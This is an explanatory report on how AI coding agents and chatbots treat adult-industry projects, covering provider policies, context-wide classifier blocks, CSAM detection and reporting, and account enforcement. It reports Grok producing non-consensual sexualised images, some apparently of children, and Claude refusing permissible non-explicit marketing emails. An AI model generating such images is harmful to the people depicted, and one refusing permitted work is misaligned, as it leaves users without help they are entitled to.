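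Many of the tags name sex acts or fetishes. Anthropic prohibits generating content "related to" fetishes. Speeding up a search over existing tags generates no such content, but proposing 200 new fetish tags might. A classifier could still flag either request, because a table of tags contains many sexual words and no sentences to explain them. The adult industry uses "teen" for performers aged 18 and 19, and a classifier for sexual content involving minors could flag that tag by mistake. This error could have much more serious consequences than an ordinary false positive.

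The upload filter has to catch prohibited videos before they appear on the site. Writing its code shouldn't break Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy, although Anthropic's exemption for content moderation applies only to its surveillance rules. If the finished filter sends each upload to a provider's model, the provider can examine every upload under the developer's account. OpenAI uses hash-matching, classifiers and blocklists to find violations. Both companies report apparent CSAM to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* says developers are best placed to address the risks of their own products because they control the design and the flow of content.

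The developer might instead have a model label old uploads and then train a small filter on the labels. Anthropic prohibits using Claude's outputs to train an AI model, including a small filter, without its authorisation, whether or not the content is sexual. OpenAI's rule also covers labels, but only when they are used to train models intended as alternatives to its own models or services. A filter that replaced OpenAI's free moderation service might count as such an alternative.

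In the editing task, the developer wants the spelling corrected in explicit video descriptions that the performers wrote. OpenAI's 2025 text allows this for content the user supplies, but it is unclear whether that includes a file the agent found. Anthropic has no such allowance, so a strict reader would treat a corrected description like a new one, but Claude may judge the work acceptable. The explicit text appears in both the input and the output, so an input or output classifier could stop it.

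The developer may also want explicit descriptions to fill the catalogue before launch. Anthropic prohibits them, and although OpenAI's usage policy doesn't, a shop's placeholder text hardly provides the kind of context the Model Spec requires. Neutral text would test the layout just as well, but the developer would need to ask for it specifically, because a request for "realistic sample data" leaves the choice to the agent.

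The undressing feature is forbidden whatever else the site sells. It falls under both companies' bans on non-consensual intimate material, and OpenAI also prohibits using someone's photorealistic likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. To limit the feature to performers editing photographs of themselves, the developer would have to confirm that the person in every photograph was the consenting account holder, and neither policy sets out an exception for such a system. Much of the code would resemble an ordinary photo editor's, so the model may have to recognise the purpose from file names, comments and the project's description.

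### What an agent sends

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can run on the user's machine while the model runs on a server. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex builds each request. It starts with its standing instructions, a list of available tools, its permissions, any instructions the user has saved and the path of the current folder. It then adds the user's message. To get more information, the model can return a command for Codex to run, such as one that prints a file. Codex runs it, adds the output to the request and sends everything back to the model. One user message can lead to hundreds of these steps.

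The developer of the video site might ask the agent why some prices display wrongly. The agent could search the project for the word "price" and get back every matching line, including a few from the performers' descriptions. Some of that text would then be in the agent's context, even though the agent hadn't opened the file of descriptions.

File and folder names can also reveal a project's subject. The *Data Dictionary* from Not Diamond, a company whose software relays Claude Code's requests, lists the working directory, file listings and version-control status among the contents of Claude Code's system prompt. The model may therefore receive a file name such as "fetish_tags.sql" before it opens any file.

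GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot Chat, can send files the user never mentions. According to GitHub's *Application card*, Copilot Chat in a code editor combines the user's question with information such as the repository's name and the files the user has open. A developer who asks about the payment form while the video descriptions are open in another tab may send both.

Agents can send images too. An agent checking the site's layout might take a screenshot of the home page, which would show the video thumbnails. An image classifier could then flag a request that was only about menu spacing.

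When Claude Code fetches a web page, it also sends the site's hostname to Anthropic, which compares it with a safety blocklist. The check doesn't include the full address or the page's contents. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the blocklist includes adult sites, so it is unclear whether Claude Code could read a competitor's home page for someone building one.

None of these accounts describes a scan of files that the agent never opens. Bolin describes no step in which Codex uploads the whole project. Anthropic says the usage data it collects from local copies of Claude Code contains no code or file paths. But in the web version, Anthropic's servers hold a copy of the whole repository, and outgoing traffic passes through a proxy for audit logging and "abuse prevention". Anthropic doesn't describe scanning the stored copy, but that doesn't rule it out. Developers who work locally have better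 reason to assume that a folder of explicit text stays on their machine if the agent never opens it.

### Why one passage can keep blocking a session

The model retains nothing from the previous request, so the agent has to resend the history each time. Bolin explains that OpenAI offers a way to refer to an earlier response, but Codex doesn't use it, partly to support customers who want OpenAI to store none of their data. Each new request therefore begins with an exact copy of the previous one.

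Suppose an explicit description enters the context in the fifth request of a task that takes 60 requests. The provider then receives the passage 56 times. If a classifier examines the whole context and scores the passage well above its threshold, every request from the fifth onwards will fail, even if the developer only types "thanks". If the score is close to the threshold, some requests may get through, and the failures will seem random.

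Reports about cybersecurity filters fit this explanation. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb reported that Claude Code was rejecting simple follow-up messages when earlier parts of a conversation contained material that triggered the filter, so security researchers had to restart their sessions. In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, a thread on the code editor Cursor's forum, a user reported getting the error after typing "hello!" in a project for scheduling work on an assembly line. Cursor's staff replied that the filter checks the full chat context. A filter for sexual content that checked the same context would presumably behave the same way, but these cases don't show that Anthropic uses such a filter on coding sessions.

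When a session's history grows too large, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, part of which is encrypted, and sends that instead. The original passage may disappear at that point, but the user can't read the encrypted part to check.

### Reports that involve sexual content

The clearest report of a coding tool rejecting sexual material concerns images. In *Bypassing 16+ and 18+ content restrictions with Composer*, an undated thread on Cursor's forum, a user had Cursor's Composer prepare pictures for ComfyUI, an image-generation program. The user then wanted Composer to check whether each picture matched the request, but got errors labeling the pictures 18+ and sometimes 16+. Cursor's staff answered that Composer sends images to another provider, whose content policies Cursor can't override.

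The user didn't post the pictures, the exact error or the name of that provider, so we can't tell whether the filter was wrong. The reply does show that a developer can choose one company's model for the code and have another company's filter examine the screenshots.

In the discussion *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, users complained that GitHub Copilot stopped suggesting code in files that contained words such as "gender" or "sex". One worked in the fashion industry, where databases ordinarily categorise by age and gender. The person who opened the discussion said the behaviour was undocumented and attributed it to a built-in list of banned words. This explanation is plausible because NYU's *Banned* describes a hidden word list in an early version of Copilot.

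The video site would need a gender field even if none of its tags were sexual, so this kind of filter would interrupt work on the database early. But the discussion doesn't show how Copilot behaves now. GitHub currently says that Copilot Chat "may include" content filtering "at times", and that it evaluates the product for risks including sexual content. It also warns that an automatic summary of a code change can repeat offensive terms from the code, which suggests that sexual words don't always stop an answer.

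In another case, the model itself refused. In *Claude is refusing to cooperate*, a post on the forum of the AI app builder Pickaxe, steve_roberts described an app that had Claude read a product's sales page and write marketing emails for it. Claude sometimes refused, usually because it judged the product to be explicitly adult or misleading. According to steve_roberts, the product was neither. Anthropic's policy doesn't prohibit non-explicit emails even about products for adults, so these refusals were probably stricter than the policy. That conclusion depends on one user's account, which doesn't include a date, the model version or the sales pages.

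### Blocks with other causes

The better documented complaints about coding tools concern cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes a system that automatically detects and blocks requests that may involve prohibited or high-risk security work. The system is separate from Anthropic's rules on sexual content, but an adult project could trigger it. For example, a subscription site needs secure logins, protection against stolen cards and defences against people who copy its videos in bulk, and an agent testing these measures might produce text that resembles an attack.

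Claude Code users noticed more of these blocks in April 2026. PiunikaWeb reported an error that mentioned "violative cyber content". One affected user, Tim Becker, had been resuming work on software exploits. ClawdBytes' *Claude Code's Phantom Policy Blocks Are Frustrating Developers* (2026) describes policy blocks during work on Firefox privacy settings. ClawdBytes suspects a filter that reacts to words such as "disabling", but reports no test of this.

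Cursor users saw a less specific message. In *Claude opus 4.7*, a thread from April 2026, a user couldn't change a setting from true to false because the request was "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy". Cursor's staff said in the assembly-line thread that Opus 4.7 had stricter cyber safeguards than Opus 4.6, so a project that had worked before could start to fail. The same message appears in *We are unable to complete this request*, where staff recalled a game developer who had apparently been blocked for using words like "explode" and "destroy". In *Getting request violated model provider acceptance policy*, the blocked task was a harmless word list, and staff called the block a false positive by Anthropic's classifier.

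The message doesn't name a category. If the video site's developer saw it, they would probably assume the sexual content had caused it, but the cause might be the login code.

A message about content filtering can be just as misleading. In May 2026, a developer reported in *Tell HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, that Claude had stopped four times with the error "Output blocked by content filtering policy" during a task involving the AGPLv3, a common software licence. This fits Anthropic's explanation that the error generally concerns the reproduction of existing text. A user of Opus 4.5 in Cursor reported the same error in *How to turn this off?*, and staff replied that the model provider did the filtering. According to Anthropic's guide to error messages, if this filter stops an answer early enough, Claude Code resends the request once and shows the error only if the second attempt also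 fails.

Employers can also block certain requests through a policy check that administrators set up on Anthropic's enterprise plan. When the check denies a request, Claude Code displays "API Error:" followed by the denial message, which ends with the administrators' instructions. An agency that builds adult sites for some clients and school sites for others might have such a check without every programmer knowing about it.

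Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that Codex treats some suspected security work differently and can reroute the request to another model. He advises users to report mistaken flags and check which model is answering. In *Image Generation Mistakenly Flags 90% of all images as "Inappropriate"*, the developer of an app that works with ChatGPT and Codex reports that the app couldn't use most of its generated pictures, including burgers, fries and a map. The developer suspected a filter for inappropriate content, but nothing in the complaint links the pictures to sex.

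In *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal*, a user of Google's coding tool, Antigravity, complained of an account-wide loss of access while working on an experimental browser project. The user denied using unauthorised software. Another user speculated that a project's content or purpose might explain such restrictions. Neither mentioned sexual material, so the case is not evidence of how Google treats adult projects.

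### What a controlled test would have to compare

Self-selected complaints like these can't establish how often coding agents reject adult projects. Many leave out the model, the date or the blocked text, and none shows whether the agent would have accepted the same task in a project without adult content.

A controlled test would use two copies of one site that differed only in subject, such as adult videos and cookery lessons. An agent would attempt the same tasks on both, and the testers would count refusals, blocks and unfinished work separately. Each task would need many attempts, because answers vary by chance. An agent that refused 5% of the time would have about a 36% chance of never refusing in 20 attempts. The testers would also need both short and long sessions, because explicit text accumulates in the context.

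OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex system card*, from September 2025, gives the coding model a score of 0.995 on sexual prompts from StrongReject, a set of tests that try to trick models into producing forbidden material. Higher scores mean more resistance to such tricks, and an earlier OpenAI model, o3, scored 0.991. A model would lose no points for also refusing to write an adult site's payment form, so the score doesn't show how well GPT-5-Codex would serve the site's developer.

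### Terms set by tools and hosts

A project that complies with the model provider's rules can still break another company's. GitLab, which hosts code and sells AI coding features, restricts which industries can use those features. Chen's *Update AUP to reflect new vendor usage policies* records a change to GitLab's acceptable use policy that lists "Adult industries or sexually explicit content and services" among prohibited fields. Under that wording, the developer of an adult site couldn't use GitLab's AI features even for the site's payment form.

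The title of the change suggests that GitLab was passing on its suppliers' rules, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI currently excludes businesses simply for being adult businesses. GitLab may have had other suppliers in mind, or it may have simplified a ban on explicit content into a ban on adult businesses. Customers have to follow GitLab's wording while it remains in force. The item concerns GitLab's AI services, so it doesn't establish whether the company would host code that the developer wrote with another tool.

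GitHub prohibits pornographic content and graphic depictions of sexual acts, including written ones. It may allow sexual material in artistic, educational, historical or journalistic contexts, but sales descriptions of pornographic videos don't obviously fit any of these. The site's code should be acceptable, but a file of explicit descriptions stored with it could break the rule, even if the performers wrote them. The developer can comply by keeping only the code on GitHub and storing the videos and descriptions on the site's own servers.

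GitHub also prohibits projects that are designed for, encourage or support making sexually explicit media of people without their consent. The undressing feature could violate this rule even if the repository contained no images. GitHub judges such projects in context and may consider their configuration, marketing and documentation, the help their maintainers give, and the sites they link to. An innocent description in the documentation would not settle the matter if the maintainers were helping users undress strangers in images.

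Some evidence suggests that GitHub enforces this rule. *VICTORY! Microsoft's GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, by the US campaign group NCOSE, reports that GitHub removed several repositories under the policy, including that of DeepFaceLab, a program for making deepfakes. NCOSE says the repository directed users to the most prolific website for sexual deepfakes. The group had been pressing GitHub to act and credits its own campaign for the policy, so its account is not neutral.

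A tool can apply its own filter to another company's model. Organisations can connect Copilot Chat to a model they pay for separately, but GitHub says the answers still pass through its systems and may be filtered there. Editors such as Cursor, app builders such as Replit and Lovable, and hosts such as Vercel also have their own terms. Before choosing tools, the developer needs to check whether the terms of each company that will handle the project restrict the adult industry, adult content or both.

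### Reporting a mistake or changing service

A developer who believes a block is mistaken can report it, though this may not unblock the current task. Claude Code and Codex both have a "/feedback" command for such reports, and GitHub accepts feedback on Copilot Chat's answers. Vaughan says that reports about Codex are used to adjust its classifiers.

If a rule actually prohibits the task, the developer can have a person do it or choose a service whose terms allow it. The undressing feature is different because its images would be nonconsensual on any service.

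Reporting a block can also disclose private material. When a user runs "/feedback" in Claude Code, Anthropic receives the full conversation, including code, and keeps it for five years. On this site, the conversation might contain performers' legal names or details from their identity documents if the agent has opened those records. Anthropic normally doesn't store prompts and answers from enterprise customers who use its zero data retention option, but even without a report, it may keep a session flagged for a policy violation for up to two years (Anthropic, *Zero data retention*). It is therefore safer for the developer to check what an agent has read before sending a report, and to keep performers' identity records out of its reach.

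## Child abuse material and sexual images of real people

If a chatbot refuses to write a love scene, a novelist can explain the project or try another company's model. Explanations rarely help with sexual material about children, and they help little with sexual images of real people made without their consent. Criminal law applies to both, and a US company that learns of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on its service must report it, so the consequences can go well beyond a refusal or a closed account.

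### Why purpose and fiction rarely matter

Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries and that each viewing harms the child in the image again. A good purpose doesn't remove that harm, and even the companies' own safety testers get no general exemption. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that US law forbids testing a model's defences with CSAM, even simulated CSAM. For most other harms, testers can try to make a model produce the forbidden output and count how often they succeed.

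The law and the companies' contracts treat written fiction differently. Google's *What is CSAM?* covers images of actual minors, altered images of an identifiable minor in a sex act, and computer-generated images that look just like a real minor in one. A written story fits none of these categories, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's bans on sexualising minors cover written fiction too.

OpenAI's response can depend on the form of the material. It bans accounts that try to obtain sexual stories about minors, and reports them to NCMEC, the US child-protection centre, when apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is involved. It reports anyone who uploads CSAM or asks a model to generate it. OpenAI has also seen cases that combine text and images, in which users upload abuse images and ask for detailed descriptions of them or use them in a fictional role-play.

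Laws on AI-generated images vary more than the companies' rules do. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI says that many CSAM statutes predate synthetic media, and it asks US state legislatures to extend them explicitly to AI-generated and altered material. A gap in the law might affect a prosecution, but it wouldn't help a user keep an account.

### From a match to a report

Companies look for known images by hash matching. A conventional hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so a resized copy would escape detection. Companies therefore use perceptual hashes, which software computes from the visible pattern of an image, so that resized or compressed copies still produce similar hashes. OpenAI explains to developers that a company needs both the matching software, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, and a list of hashes to compare uploads with.

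NCMEC maintains one such list. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. The method works because the same images circulate for years. Images of one child have appeared in reports to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over two decades, and fewer than half of the images that companies reported in 2025 were unique.

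A hash match is strong evidence about an image because people have already examined the original. For new material, companies use classifiers. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes two ways to build them. Some developers train a model on real abuse images, which requires special legal access. Others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. The combined method can miss an image in which the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. Because it relies on estimated age, it probably also produces more false flags for adult performers who look young.

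As of September 2025, OpenAI compared uploads with hashes from its own team and from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-safety tools. It also ran Thorn's classifier on uploads. Human experts looked at material only after a classifier had flagged possible abuse. The child-safety team then reported child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and banned the account immediately. A report may include the material and information about the user and the child, and NCMEC passes it to the police.

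If the user was using another company's app, OpenAI notifies that app's developer, who can ban the user. OpenAI bans developers who fail to deal with a persistent pattern. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a programme in which companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation.

In November 2026, OpenAI also introduced a milder first response to people who try to find abusive material through ChatGPT. The company can show a warning with sources of help, delete the conversation and pause the account for 24 hours. After repeated attempts, it may close the account or report the person to the authorities.

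### What US law requires companies to report

Federal law (18 USC 2258A) requires US companies to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they learn of it on their platforms or servers. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children.

Under the statute's express terms, companies don't have to search for such material. Using NCMEC's hash list is voluntary. One reason is the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. If the law compelled companies to search, courts might treat them as government agents and exclude evidence they found without a warrant.

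A company that looks less carefully for abuse material has less to report. More than 2,000 companies have registered with the CyberTipline, but just over 300 submitted reports in 2025, and five of those submitted more than 75% of the reports. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) attributes part of the gap to the cost and difficulty of obtaining detection tools. This explanation is plausible for small companies, though ROOST has an interest in it because it makes free safety software.

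The reporting duty also affects the developer of a lawful adult video site who adds an upload filter. Anthropic tells developers that US-based platforms must report when they have actual knowledge of apparent CSAM. A low classifier score alone probably doesn't amount to actual knowledge, but a moderator who opens the file and recognises abuse has it. The developer needs a reporting procedure before switching the filter on, and can't assume that a report from the model provider will be enough.

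### What the report counts include

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025, of which 1.5 million had a link to generative AI. That was up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. The AI figure has attracted attention as a measure of how many people use AI to make abuse images, but about three-quarters of it concerns training data. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives this breakdown:

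| Subject of the report, 2025 | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Material that Amazon found in training data | 1.1 million |
| Material that other companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, with no text prompt included | More than 145,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and tried to generate CSAM with text prompts | More than 30,000 |
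| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | More than 3,000 |
| Use of AI unclear | More than 133,000 |

Without Amazon's reports, the categories add up to about 330,000, still nearly five times the total for 2024. Some of that growth may come from better detection or from more companies reporting.

Amazon's reports also increased sharply from 2024, when the company and all its subsidiaries made 64,195 in total, according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026). Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said the new reports contained "very little to almost no information" about where the material came from, so the police could do little with them. Amazon replied in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* that it scans training data, including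 public web data, to remove known CSAM, and that it wasn't aware of any case in which its models had generated CSAM.

The form that companies fill in adds to the confusion. Pfefferkorn complains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that it has a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies tick for different reasons. Companies also often fail to mark files that are AI-generated. Between 2023 and 2025, they marked just over 11,000 reported files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000.

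OpenAI's reports mostly concern what people do on its services. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content for the first half of 2026. In the first half of 2025, it made 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces, so the number of reports rose by 69%. These figures don't measure the number of offenders, because OpenAI may submit several reports about one user and add supplementary reports to serious cases. It may also count the same image again if it appears in another account.

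Anthropic reported far fewer pieces of content, 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. Claude doesn't produce photorealistic images or video, so users probably uploaded most of this material. The eightfold rise could reflect more users, wider checks or more abuse. ChatGPT has far more users than Claude and also generates images, so the difference between the two companies doesn't show that its users behave worse.

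Large numbers of reports don't necessarily help the police, either. NCMEC named 12 companies whose reports in 2025 mostly lacked enough information to show where the offence had happened. They included Amazon's AI services, xAI and Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI. NCMEC says Amazon and xAI improved their reports significantly in early 2026.

### OpenAI's image classifier

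On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released its own classifier for images that may be CSAM, including images nobody has catalogued. It is free to organisations that OpenAI approves, which must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. NCMEC helped train and test the classifier, which also gives a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-generated.

OpenAI tested the new tool on images that users had uploaded. The company estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, so reviewers would have far fewer innocent images to examine.

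The gain in precision follows from these two figures. Suppose the old tool flags F images, of which A are abusive. Its precision is A/F. The new classifier flags 0.52F images and finds the same A, so:

new precision = A / 0.52F ≈ 1.9 × A/F

For example, if 100 of the old tool's 1,000 flags were correct, the new one would produce 520 flags with the same 100 correct, and the share of correct flags would rise from 10% to about 19%. This agrees with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

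The ratio isn't enough to calculate the actual precision, but it gives an upper limit on the old tool's precision. The new classifier can't find more abusive images than it flags, so A can't exceed 0.52F. At least 48% of the old tool's flags in this test were therefore wrong, though that minimum could be slightly lower if the two tools didn't find the same number of abusive images.

Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results, but each measured something different. At fal, which runs AI models that generate images and video, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This measures precision, but only for high-confidence flags. The video company invideo AI said one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which depends on its own rules as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases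 involving drawings or animations that sexualised children. This measures recall, but only for that kind of material. None of the three figures shows how many abusive photographs the classifier missed on the company's service.

On the same day, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing how the classifier works and performs. ROOST calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. The card shows a serious weakness in detecting abusive images tagged as showing Black people. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal detected about 61.3% of these images, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. At those rates, the signal would miss about 387 of every 1,000 abusive images in the first group and between 97 and 155 in each of the others.

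Rodriguez and colleagues think other companies' classifiers probably have similar biases, but nobody can check because those companies don't publish figures on this. One of the article's writers works at ROOST, which connected the classifier to its own review software at launch. This may partly explain the article's warm tone, but it doesn't affect the figures, which come from OpenAI and are unflattering.

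The classifier also performs worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. Its precision on a live service may differ greatly from its precision on a prepared test set. Independent tests would help, but few people can lawfully hold the images needed to run them. In its model card, OpenAI calls for shared benchmarks, and ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of such tools.

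### A developer's test images

A correct match can lead to a wrong conclusion about a person, as happened to Mark Russo, an independent developer who was building an app that detects nude images on a user's own device. To test it, he used NudeNet, a public dataset of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train and test nudity detectors. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Google suspended his account soon after he unzipped the dataset into his Google Drive.

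On July 31, 2025, Russo lost access to 14 years of email and to the Google services that ran his apps and their advertising. Google told him his account contained material showing a child "being sexually abused or exploited". He appealed the same day and explained where the images came from. Google rejected that appeal and a second one.

Russo also contacted NCMEC and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's tipline. The charity examined the dataset by image matching and manual review. Its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images, about one in every thousand, that the charity knew or suspected were abuse material or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims. The true number of images could be higher, since the charity didn't search for abuse images it hadn't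 seen before.

The charity sent a removal notice to Academic Torrents, which had offered the dataset since June 2019, and the site removed the images. By then the charity had found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. In a sample of 50 projects, 13 had used the dataset itself. Many researchers may therefore have had the same illegal files as Russo without knowing it.

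Google restored Russo's account months later, after a 404 Media reporter asked about it. The company said that it had detected CSAM but that its review "should have determined that the user's upload was non-malicious".

US law on possession generally requires a person to know what they have, and an automated match can't prove that knowledge. But after discovering such images, a developer can't safely keep a copy as proof of innocence. Russo sensibly told the tiplines where the dataset was and left the examination to them, though this didn't restore his account.

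A coding agent used to build a nudity detector may send test images to the model provider, which could match them to known child abuse material without knowing that they came from a public dataset. Developers can reduce this risk by asking the dataset's distributor whether a child-protection organisation has checked the images, and by not giving the agent access to them.

### Grok's edits of people's photographs

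The clearest example of what can go wrong with images of adults is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which also answers users on the social network X. xAI's rules already prohibited pornographic depictions of people's likenesses and the sexualisation of children. In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit posted photographs with Grok, and users began replying to women's pictures with requests to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly. The women hadn't agreed to this, but many of the images may not have broken xAI's rule as written, because a picture of a woman in a bikini isn't necessarily pornographic. Some of the images sexualised children.

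The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It examined a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted on X in that period, and scaled up the results. The estimate for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so with sampling error alone the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Misjudged ages add further uncertainty.

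Not all of the 3 million images are non-consensual intimate images. The group counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised and didn't check what users had asked for, so the total includes invented people and users' pictures of themselves. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's 4.4 million images over nine days were sexualised. Neither estimate measures how many real people Grok depicted without consent.

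On January 9, 2026, X limited image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers. Five days later, it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers. It also promised to block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

Tests by Reuters soon cast doubt on these changes. Nine reporters, who had agreed to the test, gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and told it that the people shown didn't consent. Grok still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and for 29 of 43 later that month. The samples are too small to give a reliable rate, but they show that the failure was not rare.

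Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on January 12, California's attorney general opened one on January 14, and the European Commission followed on January 26. California also ordered xAI to stop producing the images. In February, French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris as part of a wider investigation, and Ireland's data protection authority opened its own inquiry. The investigations concern different laws, so a decision in one wouldn't settle the others.

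### Laws on undressing tools

Laws against non-consensual intimate imagery may apply to publishing an image, making it, or supplying the software used to make it. A developer's legal risk depends on which of these acts the law covers.

The US federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Building an undressing tool is not by itself a crime under the act. Since May 19, 2026, the act has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The developer of a site where performers upload videos would probably need a removal process, even if the site offered no AI features. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, was intended to let victims sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes of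 them.

NCMEC also runs Take It Down, a removal service for people whose sexual images date from before they were 18. The service is separate from the act. It creates a hash of each image and gives the hashes to platforms that have chosen to take part. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 requests about more than 273,000 images and videos.

The United Kingdom has stricter rules on making images. Sharing intimate deepfakes without consent was already a crime there, and since February 2026 it has also been a crime to create them or ask someone to create them, even if the user never shows anyone the result. The government also announced that it would use its Crime and Policing Bill to ban creating and supplying tools designed to undress people in images, which would make developers liable as well as users.

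A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing manipulated intimate images without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. In May 2026, EU negotiators also provisionally agreed to add a ban to the AI Act on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or CSAM, with compliance required by December 2, 2026. The ban would also cover systems sold without reasonable safeguards against such use, which could affect ordinary image editors as well as undressing apps.

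Developers of photo editors therefore can't rely on their innocent purpose. They need to test whether their product can undress people in photos and block it from doing so, particularly if they sell it in Europe. App stores are another reason. In *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Aquino (2026) warns developers on Google Play that adding AI features to an app risks producing such images.

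An undressing tool is even riskier if someone uses it on a photograph of a child. NCMEC reports that schoolchildren have used "nudify" apps on their classmates, and the image produced may count as CSAM even though the original photograph was harmless. Requiring users to be adults doesn't prevent this, because the developer would also have to check the age of the person in the photograph.

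## How accounts are warned, restricted and banned

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The total covers every kind of violation, including use of Claude from unsupported countries, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the bans concerned sexual content. Anthropic and OpenAI describe milder penalties that can precede a ban, but neither promises to use them first.

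### From a flag to a ban

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Automated signal | Classifiers; hash checks on uploaded images | Classifiers, hash checks and blocklists |
| Adding up violations | Thresholds across a developer's whole account | A record of each account's violations |
| Human review | Staff investigate appeals | Staff typically confirm violations that could lead to closure, and review appeals (2024) |
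| Warning | Yes | Yes, often automatic |
| Tighter limits on content | Extra instructions in the prompt; blocked answers | Blocked answers; limits on sharing a chat |
| Throttling | Yes | Only a general power to limit access |
| Temporary suspension | Yes | Yes, including a 24-hour pause |
| Termination | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal | Form available after logging in | Link in the notification email |

According to OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024, an automated system tracks each account's violations over time and sends warnings that the account could be closed. If the misuse continues, OpenAI may disable the service concerned or close the account. It can skip the earlier steps for severe violations, such as uploading CSAM.

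Anthropic gives repeated violations as one reason for a ban. Its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says that warnings to API customers, the developers who connect their own software to Claude, depend on "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior" across the whole account. Anthropic doesn't publish the thresholds. It says that a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation, but it doesn't say whether blocked requests count towards a warning. A novelist whose love scenes keep getting blocked by mistake therefore can't tell whether the blocks count against the account.

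In 2025 Anthropic's help pages said the company could go beyond adding instructions to flagged prompts and temporarily make its detection more sensitive for repeat violators. It could remove the stricter filter after a period with few or no violations. Someone writing adult content under such a filter would probably get more false flags.

A warning from OpenAI doesn't by itself suspend or close an account. OpenAI's examples of what can lead to a warning include sexual content involving minors, harassment and attempts to bypass safeguards. Explicit material about adults isn't among them, but a novelist who keeps disguising a prompt to get a more explicit scene could be warned for trying to bypass safeguards.

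OpenAI can also remove a product while leaving its maker's account open. In 2024 it automatically took down some GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT that users publish in a store) that weren't suitable for all ages. The maker of a GPT for adult fiction could lose their audience this way.

A ban can affect more than one account. OpenAI may close a user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through someone else's account and forbids others from giving them access. At a small adult studio, a colleague who lends a banned programmer a login would be breaking Anthropic's rules.

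### OpenAI's 24-hour pause

Since November 16, 2026, OpenAI has been able to warn users who try to find child abuse material through ChatGPT, remove the conversation and impose a 24-hour pause. Specialist support stays available during the pause, and repeated violations can bring longer restrictions before OpenAI closes the account, Newsroom America reports.

OpenAI developed the approach with child-protection groups, including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) notes that Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania also contributed and had independently evaluated a trial of such warnings. The aim is to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help, which an immediate ban might do less well.

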